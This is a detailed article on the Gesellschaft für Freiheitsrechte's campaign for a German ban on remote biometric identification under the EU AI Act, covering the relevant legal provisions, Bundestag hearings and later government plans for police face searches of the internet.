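# The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's campaign for a German ban on remote biometric identification under the EU AI Act

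## The coalition's promise and the gaps in the AI Act, 2021 to March 2024

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a 2024 regulation, sets common rules for AI systems in all member states and bans a few practices. It partly bans remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their face, gait, voice or other bodily traits. The Act lets member states adopt stricter rules, and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF, in English the Society for Civil Rights) asked Germany to ban the practice completely. German governments have since worked on bills that would give the police more biometric powers.

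The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF) is a non-profit association in Berlin that defends civil rights through the courts. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of European digital rights groups, credits the idea to Ulf Buermeyer, later GFF's president, who had studied at Columbia Law School how American groups such as the ACLU use lawsuits to protect digital rights (*Member in the Spotlight*, 2020). GFF gives 14 September 2015 as its founding date. Its best-known early success came in 2020, when the Federal Constitutional Court found that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had been tapping internet traffic abroad under an unconstitutional law. GFF also writes studies, statements and draft laws, and a draft law became its main tool in this campaign. More than 4,800 supporting members and thousands of donors pay for its work, and it takes no government money. EDRi has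 listed GFF as a member since 2019, but GFF's FAQ describes its status as "observer", so its exact standing in the network is unclear. EDRi's publications are its own work, not GFF's.

### Live and recorded faces

The AI Act defines a remote biometric identification system as one that identifies people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance", by comparing their biometric data with a reference database (current text, reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Unlocking a phone with one's face falls outside the definition because the phone only confirms that one person is who they claim to be, which has little effect on anyone's rights (*Recital 17*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

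Real-time identification systems capture biometric data, compare it and produce a result without significant delay. For example, a camera at a railway station compares each passing face with a list of wanted people, and an officer gets an alert while the person is still on the platform. Retrospective identification, which the Act calls "post", works on recorded material. For example, a supermarket camera films a theft, and some days later the police compare the thief's face with their own collection of photographs. Short delays still count as real-time, to prevent users from avoiding the stricter rules by waiting a moment, but the Act does not specify a number of minutes. AlgorithmWatch's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023), a policy brief by a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, adds that people do not know their faces are being compared and that many modern cameras already have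 the function built in.

### Two pledges and a German reservation

The Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the liberal FDP formed a government at the end of 2021. Their coalition agreement, *Mehr Fortschritt wagen* (2021), promised in its passage on the AI Act that "biometric recognition in public space" would be ruled out under European law. The government later quoted this sentence to the Bundestag, the German parliament, and called the agreement decisive for its position. Elsewhere, the agreement rejected blanket video surveillance and "the use of biometric capture for surveillance purposes", and promised to guarantee a right to anonymity in public and on the internet.

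The promise about European law is broader than the other sentence. It is not limited to particular purposes and does not distinguish live from recorded material. The other sentence is limited by the words "for surveillance purposes", and a government that wanted flexibility could argue about what counts as surveillance.

It had a free hand, too. Because of the 2021 election the previous government had submitted no opinion on the European Commission's draft, so the new coalition could write the German position from scratch. By November 2022 the Council, in which the member states' governments negotiate, was close to a common text. On 8 November, 24 civil society organisations wrote to the German government to remind it of its promise. Their letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric Surveillance in Publicly Accessible Spaces* (2022), listed four gaps in the Council's draft ban:

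- It covered only real-time identification.
- It bound only law enforcement agencies and those acting for them.
- It had a list of exceptions that undermined much of its substance.
- It gave way wherever a member state invoked national security.

The government also sent the Council a written position bearing the same date. Basic Thinking's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023) quotes the decisive passage from a copy published by the civil rights group Digitalcourage. Germany opposed real-time surveillance, but held that European law must not rule out retrospective identification, for example when investigators evaluate evidence. A month later, on 6 December, the Council adopted its common text. In a declaration for the minutes, Rat der Europäischen Union's *Erklärung Deutschlands* (2022), the government supported the text but saw room for improvement on some points, for which it referred to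 its position of 8 November. So opposition to a European ban on retrospective identification remained German policy for the talks with the European Parliament.

The opposition party Die Linke asked whether this breached the coalition agreement. In its reply of August 2023, printed in Deutscher Bundestag's *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung* (2023), the government said it did not. It argued that the agreement rejects biometric capture "for surveillance purposes", and that Germany had only asked that European law not exclude retrospective identification. Any use by German authorities would still need a legal basis that satisfies the constitution.

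The government's last point is fair. A practice that EU law leaves open is not automatically lawful in Germany, and comparing a face from a crime scene with a police file is arguably not surveillance in the sense of the second pledge. But the government did not address the first pledge, which concerned European law and any kind of recognition in public space. The critics were right about that pledge, because the coalition had promised to have the practice excluded at EU level and its government then asked the EU not to exclude half of it. In the same reply, the government avoided saying whether it supported the clause that would let member states authorise real-time identification themselves, and pointed to the continuing negotiations.

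### How Parliament's ban shrank

The European Parliament entered those negotiations with a stricter position, adopted on 14 June 2023, that supported a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*. After three days of talks in December, the negotiators agreed to let police use remote biometric identification in public spaces under certain conditions, although some lawmakers had argued for a complete ban to the end, according to Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. Parliament did get a ban on building facial recognition databases from images on the internet.

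It is hard to tell how much of this was Germany's doing. According to an investigation reported in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*, France was the main force behind the amendments that let police and border agencies get around the ban. EDRi, which was critical of the result, later counted the German and Austrian representatives among the most outspoken about the dangers of real-time identification. Germany's reservation was about recorded material, and on that point the final Act gave the German government what it had asked for.

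According to European Sources Online, Parliament approved the compromise on 13 March 2024, the Council approved it on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July.

### What the Act forbids the police to do live

Article 5(1)(h) forbids the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. It forbids only use, so companies may still make and sell the systems. Publicly accessible spaces are physical places, so the ban does not cover the internet; the German government had confirmed that reading of the Council's draft in August 2023. The ban also does not apply to a supermarket that scans its customers for its own purposes, because that is not law enforcement. Such scanning is instead subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the processing of biometric data in Article 9.

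The police may still identify people live where this is strictly necessary for one of three objectives:

- the targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and the search for missing persons;
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack that is a genuine threat, whether present or merely foreseeable;
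- locating or identifying a person suspected of an offence that appears in Annex II of the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

Annex II lists murder, rape, terrorism and hostage-taking, but also drug trafficking, sabotage and environmental crime. "Foreseeable" is perhaps the loosest word in the list of exceptions, since police can foresee a terrorist threat at almost any large event.

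The police may rely on an exception only if their member state has passed a law that permits the use, names the objectives and offences it covers, and regulates authorisation and supervision. They must then assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though in urgent cases they may register it later. Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency the police may start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all data and results. Even with authorisation, they may use the system only to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted person, within limits of time and place, and a match alone cannot justify a decision with adverse legal effects. They must also notify the data protection authority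 and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, of each use.

Live identification by German police under Article 5(1)(h) is illegal unless Germany passes a national law allowing it, so the Bundestag does not have to act to keep it illegal. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

### The weaker rules for recordings

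The Act permits retrospective identification but classes it as "high-risk", which subjects it to special duties. Article 26(10), reproduced on the Commission's page *Article 26*, sets the rules for police. Police who use such a system to search for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. An administrative authority may grant it if a court can review the decision. The paragraph does not restrict searches to listed serious offences or set a minimum sentence, so a shoplifting case can qualify as well as a murder case.

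The police do not need authorisation when they use the system for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" on the basis of objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The supermarket thief from the earlier example seems to fit this description exactly, since there is a recording of the theft and the police want to identify the thief. If so, the most ordinary use of the technology requires no prior authorisation.

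Article 26(10) does rule out untargeted use for law enforcement, without any link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a missing person. It also requires the police to record each use in the file and report on their use every year. Here too, a match alone cannot justify a decision that harms someone.

Even these duties are not yet in force. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) gives 2 August 2026 as the date they were originally due to apply. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 meant to simplify the rules, postpones the section containing Article 26 to 2 December 2027 for the class of high-risk systems that includes remote biometric identification. Systems already in service by then and intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly.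 A police force that installs a face search before December 2027 may therefore run it for years before the Act's rules on recordings apply to it. Until then, the limits have to come from data protection law and German law.

### Scraped images and national leeway

Article 5(1)(e), the scraping ban, is stricter in form. It forbids anyone to sell, put into service for this purpose or use AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". It has no exceptions for the police and has applied since February 2025. EDRi names the American company Clearview AI as the typical case. But the ban doesn't cover voices, and it applies only to untargeted scraping that builds or expands a database. These limits became important when German ministers wanted the police to search the internet for suspects' faces.

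The last sentence of Article 5(5) of the Act lets member states pass "more restrictive laws" on remote biometric identification, as long as these comply with the rest of EU law. Article 26(10) has a matching sentence for retrospective systems. The postponement of Article 26 probably makes little difference to this freedom, because the sentence in Article 5(5) has applied since 2025 and is not limited to real-time systems, although it appears in a paragraph about them.

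The final Act still has all four gaps that the 24 organisations listed in November 2022. The ban covers only live identification, applies only to law enforcement, and allows exceptions, and Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for national security from the Act entirely. Germany could close the first three gaps by national law.

### The allies turn to national law

EDRi's Reclaim Your Face campaign opposed what EDRi calls biometric mass surveillance. EDRi saw the partial ban in the Commission's 2021 draft as a sign that lawmakers were listening. When the final text fell short of its demand, the campaign turned to the member states.

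In Germany, the push for a national ban began on 13 March 2024, the day of the vote in Strasbourg, when 17 organisations asked the members of the Bundestag to forbid all remote biometric identification, both real-time and retrospective. Their letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024), called on the governing parties to keep their two pledges of 2021 and argued that a national ban was needed because a complete ban had failed at EU level. The signatories argued that people who must expect to be identifiable at every step will use their freedoms less, and that members of marginalised groups in particular will stay away from demonstrations if they fear reprisals. They applied the same argument to recordings, since the authorities can also use these to compile a comprehensive profile of a person. These objections would still apply if the software made no errors.

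The signatories were allies of GFF, including Amnesty International, the Chaos Computer Club, the Catholic charity Caritas and an umbrella group of legal aid associations for football fans. AlgorithmWatch's copy of the letter and the copy in Humanistische Union's *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024) list the same 17 names, and GFF is not among them.

EDRi then published a handbook for campaigners on 27 May, *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), written by its head of policy, Ella Jakubowska. The organisations she thanked by name for their part in the long collaboration on the Act do not include GFF either. Jakubowska considered Germany and Austria the most likely countries to adopt a full ban and noted that a Bundestag hearing had already explored the possibility.

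Her guide describes two routes. Campaigners can try to stop any law that would authorise live identification, since without one the EU ban stands. This is easier, and parliamentary compromise cannot weaken the ban, but a new majority could later pass such a law. An express national ban would be more durable. Jakubowska advised that it should go beyond the AI Act, because lawmakers could dismiss a copy of the EU rule as redundant. Where a government insists on authorising live identification, she suggested narrowing the law, for instance by raising the four-year threshold to six years or deleting the exemptions for urgent cases.

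Some of the guide's legal claims go further than the text of the Act. EDRi holds that retrospective identification by the police is in effect forbidden until a member state has adapted its law to the Act. But Article 5(5) requires a national law only for live use. Article 26(10), which covers retrospective use, has no such rule and instead puts duties on whoever operates the system. In Germany, the stronger argument for the same result is the constitutional one that the government itself had conceded in 2023. EDRi also reads the Act as treating remote identification by shops and other private bodies as already illegal. The recital it quotes says only that data protection authorities have prohibited such uses in the past, which is weaker than a ban in the law itself.

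EDRi offered a one-sentence model provision for the full ban, which cites the two leeway clauses and the data protection rules and prohibits "the use of remote biometric identification systems". EDRi warned that campaigners might have to adapt the wording to their own criminal and police laws. GFF took on that task for Germany and presented a draft ban for the Federal Data Protection Act in June 2024.

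## GFF's draft of a complete ban, spring and summer 2024

The Bundestag discussed a national ban before GFF presented its own text. On 15 May 2024 its digital committee held a hearing on how much freedom the AI Act leaves to national lawmakers. It had asked the experts in advance how Germany could frame a ban without exceptions, and in which law. The European Commission's *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog* (2024) confirmed that live identification by the police stays illegal if a member state does nothing, and that member states may pass stricter rules for recordings. It did not say outright that stricter rules could include a complete ban, and it suggested no place for one in German law.

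At the hearing, Kilian Groß of the Commission added that member states may restrict how people use an AI system but may not keep the product off the market, according to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024). A German law could therefore forbid the police from using face recognition software, but not forbid a company from selling it.

Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch wanted the German law implementing the AI Act to include a ban without exceptions. In his view, this would only make the existing legal position explicit, since no German statute permitted the technology. Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv was more concerned with shops and other private users. She said that people can already complain about private cameras under the GDPR but can hardly enforce their rights in practice, and that face recognition would make this worse. She proposed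 using the leeway in the GDPR to ban private use. Nicole Büttner-Thiel, representing the start-up association, asked for as little national lawmaking as possible to avoid a patchwork of rules in Europe, though she was speaking about AI in general.

David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, spent his opening statement on the choice of supervisory authorities. GFF later cited his written opinion for the idea of placing a ban in the Federal Data Protection Act. The government was already amending that Act through a bill on credit scoring, trade secrets and cooperation between data protection authorities. The interior committee set a hearing on the bill for 24 June, and the Greens nominated Simone Ruf of GFF as an expert.

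### Police use without a statute

Ruf submitted her opinion, *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*, on 20 June. Besides commenting on other parts of the bill, it describes the dangers of the technology and makes the legal case for a ban. The German state may interfere with a basic right only if a statute allows it. Ruf (2024) found no statute that specifically permits remote biometric identification, whether to investigate crimes or to prevent danger, and concluded that any police use was unlawful. Investigators had relied on a combination of provisions in the Code of Criminal Procedure on long-term observation, technical surveillance equipment and computerised data matching (§§ 163f, 100h and 98a). In her view, these are too unspecific for so serious an intrusion, and combining them does not make them specific enough.

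Earlier in 2024, a parliamentary inquiry had revealed that police in Saxony tracked suspects with a live face recognition system called PerIS, as reported in Biometric Update's *German lawmakers call for bans on biometric surveillance*. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the interior committee that the cameras were in vans at the roadside. Saxony's data protection office said in June that this use could be unconstitutional. Marx named five more states where police had secretly used the same technology: North Rhine-Westphalia, Brandenburg, Baden-Württemberg, Berlin and Lower Saxony.

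In 2019, Saxony created an express statutory power for remote biometric identification in public space, but did not renew it after the first evaluation that the law required. Ruf attributes this to a lack of results. Without that power, Saxony's police used the technology under general provisions.

This history explains why GFF asked the Bundestag for an express ban rather than asking it to leave the law unchanged. At the hearing, Misbah Khan, a Green member of the committee, suggested to Ruf that Germany could refrain from passing any law that permits the technology. Ruf replied that the police were already using it without such a law. An express ban would also spare courts from working through the conditions of several data protection rules in cases about private use.

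### What the federation may forbid

EU law was the easier part of the argument. Besides the leeway in the AI Act, Ruf relied on Article 9(4) of the GDPR, which lets member states add conditions and limitations for biometric data. The Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and prosecutors, sets only minimum standards. GFF's text also stays within the limit that Groß had described, because it bans processing data but not selling systems. It is debatable whether a complete ban counts as a "limitation" under the GDPR, but Ruf thought it did.

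The German constitution posed a harder problem because it gives the federation no general power over data protection. The federation may regulate data processing only in fields it already governs, such as criminal law, customs and border protection, or the economy. These powers cover criminal investigations, the federal police at the border and private companies. The 16 states, each with its own police law, are mostly responsible for preventing danger, and Ruf accepted that the federation cannot impose a ban in that area.

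A ban in Part 3 of the Federal Data Protection Act would still bind state police, who do most ordinary police work, whenever they investigate a crime. State police act under state police law when they watch a square to prevent a fight, but under the federal Code of Criminal Procedure when they investigate the fight afterwards. Section 500 of that Code applies Part 3 to state authorities whenever they process personal data under the Code.

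However, § 500 applies only where the Code does not provide otherwise, and the Federal Data Protection Act generally gives way to more specific statutes. Ruf saw no difficulty in this as long as no such statute addressed remote biometric identification, and in June 2024 none did. GFF's ban would have stopped the police from relying on existing provisions, but the Bundestag could still have written a new power into the Code. The government began planning such powers that August.

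### The wording

GFF proposed five short insertions. New paragraphs in §§ 22 and 48 would prohibit processing personal data with remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces. The new paragraph in § 22, in the part of the Act that supplements the GDPR, would cover companies and public bodies, and the one in § 48, in Part 3, would cover the police.

The other three insertions concern data already collected. §§ 23, 24 and 49 regulate when public bodies, private bodies and the police may use data for a new purpose. GFF wanted to add a ban on processing data from remote biometric identification in public spaces if the data was collected under other laws.

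GFF proposed the second ban because of the limits of federal power. A state could still allow face recognition in its police law and hand the results to investigators. Section 161(3) of the Code of Criminal Procedure restricts the use of such results as evidence, but Ruf pointed out that it does not stop investigators from using them as a lead or as grounds for an initial suspicion. In practice a lead may be enough, because once investigators know whom to look for, they can gather other evidence.

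Suppose a state has passed such a law. Its police expect violence at a football match, so they compare every face in recorded footage from the streets around the stadium with a database of photographs. One face matches, and they pass the name to colleagues investigating an assault. The table shows how the AI Act and GFF's text would each apply to this case, assuming that all the Act's rules on recordings are already in effect.

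| Step | AI Act alone | With GFF's text |
|---|---|---|
| State police search the footage to prevent violence | Possible if there is a link to a genuine threat of a crime | No change, because the federation cannot forbid it |
| Investigators use the match as a lead | Possible, but the match alone cannot justify a decision that harms the person | Unlawful under § 49 |
| Investigators search the footage themselves | Possible, without authorisation if it is the first identification of a suspect | Unlawful under § 48 |

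GFF's text would not stop the first search, but it would keep the result out of the criminal case. The state police could still act on the match to prevent violence, for example by sending officers to look for the person.

The wording has two weak points. It uses the AI Act's term "publicly accessible spaces", which does not cover the internet, so an online search for a suspect's face would probably fall outside the ban, at least if the police started from a private photograph. It also doesn't mention recordings, and relies on the Act's general definition of remote biometric identification, which covers both live and retrospective systems. But a lawyer for the police could argue that a computer searching recordings at headquarters is not in use "in" a public space. Ruf plainly meant to include that case and suggested explaining the terms in the official reasons for the law, but adding a few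 words to the provision itself would have been safer.

### Is a search of recordings less intrusive?

The EU legislator treated live identification as the more serious problem because, according to Recital 32 of the AI Act, its effects on a person are immediate and there is little opportunity for further checks or corrections.

Ruf conceded that a live match tells the police where a person is, so they can seize that person at once, and that this may be a risk specific to live systems. But she argued that recordings have their own risks. Investigators can work through months of material and piece together where someone went and whom they met. The prospect of such searches is also a reason to store footage for longer, and people may feel more intimidated if the police can analyse today's footage at any time in the future. She also rejected the recital's point about checks. Nothing in the technology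 makes an officer verify a match from a recording before acting on it, so the law has to prescribe a procedure that does.

She then compared the distinction with the case law of the Federal Constitutional Court. The court assesses how serious an intrusion is by, among other things, the kind and amount of data, the number of people affected, whether they gave any cause for it, whether the police act in secret, and whether people can defend themselves in court. She did not list delay among these factors. The court also held in 2018 that a comparison interferes with a person's rights even if it finds no match, so the search in the football example affects everyone whose face the police took from the footage.

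This is a good argument against treating all recordings as harmless, but a less convincing one for banning every search of them. If police compare one shoplifter's face with their own photographs, they create no movement profile and scan no crowd. The court's criteria would allow lawmakers to treat that search more leniently than a search of a whole city's cameras. GFF preferred a clear rule, and covert police use gives some support for one, since investigators had already stretched provisions written for other purposes.

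GFF's draft contains no exceptions, so investigators could not use remote biometric identification even to look for an abducted child, which the AI Act would let member states permit. Ruf's opinion doesn't discuss such a case, but argues generally that systems so prone to error cannot contribute to effective police work.

### The argument from errors

That answer depends on how accurate the software is, and Ruf gave no error rates. Her sources for the poor performance of face recognition included the Chaos Computer Club's 2018 criticism of the hit rate in a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station. She cited the 2018 study *Gender Shades* for the higher error rates among people who are not white, but that study dealt with software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, not software that identifies people. She had a more direct source in a 2023 paper on face recognition by an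 international working group on data protection.

Even a small error rate can matter in a crowd. Marx told the committee that busy stations and airports can see several hundred thousand people a day. If, for illustration, 200,000 people pass the cameras in a day and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, there are 200 false alarms. If ten wanted people also pass and the software recognises all of them, only 10 of the 210 alarms are correct, or about 5 percent. With an error rate of one in 10,000, there are 20 false alarms and a third of all alarms are correct. A police force might well find the system useful at that level, provided officers check each alarm before they stop anyone.

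For recordings, the size of the database also matters. If software compares one face with three million stored faces and errs once in a million comparisons, it will produce about three wrong candidates. An investigator may be able to rule them out quickly, but each has come under suspicion because of a resemblance.

This part of GFF's case gets weaker as the software gets better. Marx, who was on GFF's side, told the committee that make-up, glasses or ageing no longer easily fool the algorithms, and that people cannot hide from them. His point is in tension with Ruf's but does not strictly contradict it, because a system can be hard to evade and still mistake one stranger for another. A campaign that relies on both claims still has to explain which one it would keep if errors became rare.

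Most of Ruf's other reasons would still apply, and some would get stronger. More accurate software produces more reliable movement profiles and gives demonstrators more reason to expect to be identified. The search would still cover people who gave no cause for it, usually without their knowledge. A stolen database of faces would still do lasting harm, because people can't change their faces the way they can change a password. Discrimination would only partly disappear. If the police have recorded members of some groups more often than others, even a flawless search of police photographs will find members of those groups more often.

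### The hearing of 24 June

According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 80. Sitzung* (2024), Marx asked the interior committee for an unambiguous ban on face recognition in public spaces and reminded the governing parties of their coalition agreement. Besides the covert observations in Saxony, he cited two other cases. After the G20 summit in Hamburg, he said, the police had analysed the faces of more than 100,000 people and ignored an order to delete the data. Nearly five million facial images from a police database had also gone to a Fraunhofer research institute for software tests, again without a legal basis.

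Eike Richter, a law professor at the Hamburg police academy whom the FDP had nominated, saw no constitutional obstacle to a ban. He said the technology was already illegal unless a statute permitted it, but that this rule was evidently not working. He therefore thought an express ban worth considering and compared it with the ban on torture in the Code of Criminal Procedure, which also prohibits something that would be illegal anyway. He called the ban a political choice and concluded that basic rights do not oblige parliament to pass one. *Data protection amendment*, a report by the German technology news site Heise, overstated his position. Its headline had "police & activists" supporting a ban, although Richter spoke as a legal scholar, and the report added that the constitution might even require one.

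Whether the ban should cover private users was more contentious. Manuel Höferlin of the FDP noted that the bill would limit the Act's provision on video surveillance, § 4, to public bodies, and asked whether private face recognition needed a separate rule. Richter replied that a single ban might not be able to cover everyone, and that lawmakers might have to leave private users out, as with video surveillance. He added that lawmakers would need to be clear about which law's leeway they were using, because the AI Act regulates systems and data protection law regulates the processing of data.

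Ruf rejected the comparison. She said that an ordinary video recording is not in itself biometric data, whereas face recognition always processes biometric data, for which the GDPR expressly permits stricter national rules. Her argument was the stronger one, because Article 9(4) of the GDPR does not distinguish between public and private users. Richter's question about the leeway is also less of a problem for GFF than it sounds, because GFF's draft forbids the processing of data and can rely on the GDPR for private users.

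None of the ten experts the committee had invited represented a police force or a prosecutor's office. Steffen Janich of the AfD asked Richter for a different position on face recognition and for his view of the security authorities' concerns, but Richter addressed only the constitutional question. GFF's proposal thus met legal doubts about its reach, but there was little discussion of the practical case for the technology, such as the number of crimes it might help solve.

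Enforcement was another difficulty, because if police forces had used face recognition without a legal basis and ignored a deletion order, they might ignore an express ban as well. Marx complained that data protection authorities lacked the means to compel them. Ulrich Kelber, then the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection, asked the committee to delete § 20(7) of the Federal Data Protection Act, which prevents his office from ordering other authorities to comply immediately. He said that as long as the provision stands, even the most serious violations can continue for years while a court case is pending. The government's bill contained neither Kelber's change nor GFF's ban.

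## The governments' plans for face searches on the internet, August 2024 to 2025

In August 2024, two months after GFF asked the Bundestag for a ban, Interior Minister Nancy Faeser of the SPD drafted a bill to let the police search the internet for faces. Investigators would compare a photo of a wanted person, or a still from a video of a violent crime, with pictures on social media to identify or locate the person. Ruf's draft ban would probably not have stopped these searches, because it covered only physical spaces.

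The ministry was partly reacting to the case of Daniela Klette, according to Biometric Update's *Draft bill allowing German police to search web with facial recognition panned*. Klette, a former member of the left-wing terrorist group Red Army Faction, had evaded the police for 30 years before her arrest in February 2024. The journalist Michael Colborne had identified her with Facebook photos and PimEyes, a commercial search engine for faces. The ministry thought the police could find Islamist militants in the same way, and stressed that it did not plan live face recognition in public spaces. The detectives' union BDK supported the bill. It saw no sense in barring the police from using the internet to find unknown suspects when investigative journalists may do so, though it did not want "conditions like those in China".

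The Greens, who governed with the SPD, were hesitant. Konstantin von Notz, deputy chair of their parliamentary group, recalled the coalition's 2021 promise and said people who use a social network do not give up their constitutional rights. D64, a digital policy association, warned on 12 August that the police would search every holiday photo on social media for chance hits in the background.

### The security package after Solingen

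On 23 August an Islamist carried out a deadly knife attack at a festival in Solingen. The coalition responded with a "security package" of two bills. In a Bundestag committee report, it argued that the threat from Islamist terrorism remained high and had grown since the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, and that right-wing terrorism was also a great danger. Faeser's plan predated the Solingen attack, but now all three governing parties backed it, and the Bundestag voted on it eight weeks after the attack. The package also gave the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees, which decides on asylum applications, the power to search the internet for faces.

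GFF rejected these plans on 11 September 2024 in its *Kurzbewertung aktueller Vorhaben im Migrations- und Sicherheitsrecht*. It complained that the bills did not specify how the search would work, although the technical design largely determines how deeply a search intrudes on people's rights. In GFF's view, the police would violate the constitution and the scraping ban if they built their own database of faces from the internet. Nor could they lawfully use PimEyes, because the state may not rely on a company that breaks the AI Act and data protection law. This is a good answer to the detectives' union, since the journalists' advantage came from a database that the police could not lawfully copy.

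GFF thought the migration office's power disproportionate from the outset, because establishing someone's identity matters less than preventing a terrorist attack. The software also makes more mistakes with people who are not white, and a false match can have grave consequences for an asylum seeker. GFF also suggested improvements to the police powers in case the Bundestag passed them anyway. The bill allowed searches for the offences listed in § 100a of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which include some cannabis offences, and GFF wanted the stricter list in § 100b. It also noted that the bill excluded live images and videos but not live voices.

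The interior committee held its hearing on 23 September. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme der Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte e.V*, Lincoln (2024) objected on GFF's behalf that each measure deserved its own debate and hearing. On the same day, 21 organisations published an open letter, Digitale Gesellschaft's *Haltung zeigen*, asking members of the Bundestag to oppose every form of remote biometric identification in Germany. They quoted both pledges of 2021 and pointed out that the AI Act expressly lets member states adopt a ban. AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and the Chaos Computer Club signed the letter, but GFF did not.

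### What passed and what failed

The Bundestag passed both bills on 18 October 2024, and they went to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, the same day. The asylum bill did not need the Bundesrat's consent and took effect on 31 October. The Bundesrat rejected the counter-terrorism bill, which required its consent, according to Bundesregierung's *Greater security for Germany*. The table compares the migration office's power under Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der inneren Sicherheit und des Asylsystems* (2024) with the main power that the Federal Criminal Police Office would have received under Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2024).

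| | Migration office (§ 15b Asylum Act) | Federal Criminal Police Office |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a search | An asylum seeker has no valid passport and milder means cannot establish identity or nationality | Suspicion that someone has committed, or will soon commit, an offence on the § 100b list |
| Data | Photo | Face or voice |
| Court order | Not required | Required; in an emergency within three days |
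| Live data from the internet | Excluded | Excluded |
| Outcome | In force | Rejected |

The Bundesrat thus stopped the searches for suspected terrorists, which the coalition had limited to a list of serious crimes and made subject to a court order. It let through the searches for people not suspected of a crime, which GFF had considered harder to justify. FDP's *Wir lassen weitere Schritte folgen* (2024) blamed the states led by the CDU and CSU, the conservative parties then in opposition. The two parties can hardly have objected to face searches in principle, because they put them into their own coalition agreement half a year later.

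The rejected bill met two of GFF's demands by using the § 100b list and excluding live voices. It is unclear how much GFF contributed to this.

§ 15b has several safeguards. Officials must check every match by eye, and doubt about a match may not count against the asylum seeker. They must inform the person before the search, may not use the data for other purposes and must delete it once they no longer need it to establish identity or nationality. The country of origin must not learn of the search. An independent research body is to evaluate the power over three years.

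The Bundestag left the technical design of the searches to a government regulation, and the migration office may not start searching until it is issued. The regulation must also limit any technically necessary storage of pictures from the internet, so lawmakers had at least considered that the office might need a collection. FDP-Fraktion (2024) said that the whole law was compatible with the AI Act, but § 15b does not show how and leaves GFF's question for the government to answer. In 2025, members of Die Linke argued in a parliamentary question that the office could not compare faces with pictures from the internet without AI systems that the EU forbids (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025).

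### The same plan under a new coalition

The coalition agreement that CDU, CSU and SPD signed on 5 May 2025 promises to let security authorities compare biometric data with public internet data after the event, "also by means of artificial intelligence", for certain purposes. The passage appears in *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service. A police search engine for faces is difficult to reconcile with the online anonymity promised in the 2021 coalition agreement, which the SPD had also signed.

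Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt's ministry wrote two drafts dated 26 June 2025, which the news site netzpolitik.org published in July. The ministry put everything that did not need the Bundesrat's consent into the first draft, so a defeat there like the one in October 2024 could no longer stop the whole plan. At the time, the police could compare a photo only with their own records. The drafts would let them compare it with any publicly accessible picture on the internet to identify people, find them or link them to a crime, but not in live comparisons. The police could also use the searches to identify and locate contacts, victims and witnesses, although the FDP had said the 2024 package excluded witnesses.

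On 8 August, 20 organisations asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz and three of his ministers to withdraw the plans. Their letter, Chaos Computer Club's *Alle werden überwacht* (2025), also opposed merging police databases for automated analysis and using software by the American company Palantir. GFF did not sign this letter either. Both letters came from its allies, but GFF had made their central legal argument in September 2024. The ministries were still discussing the drafts in January 2026, and Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026) succeeded them in March.

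### Why a face search needs a database

Both letters asserted that the police could search the internet for a face only with a huge database of faces. This follows from the way a search engine for faces works:

1. A program called a crawler follows links from page to page and downloads the pictures it finds.
2. Software locates each face and turns it into a template, a series of numbers that describes its features. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar numbers.
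3. The engine stores the templates with the web addresses of the pictures and sorts them into an index, so that it can find similar templates without going through all of them.
4. When a user uploads a photo, the engine makes a template of it, looks up the closest ones in the index and shows the pages they came from.

The last step is quick because the engine has done the others in advance. Without an index, software can still compare two given pictures, for example a suspect's photo with one from a particular Facebook profile. But to find an unknown person, the police would have to repeat the first two steps for every case. A crawler that could download and process 1,000 pictures a second would need almost four months for ten billion pictures, and if it deleted them afterwards, it would have to start again for the next suspect.

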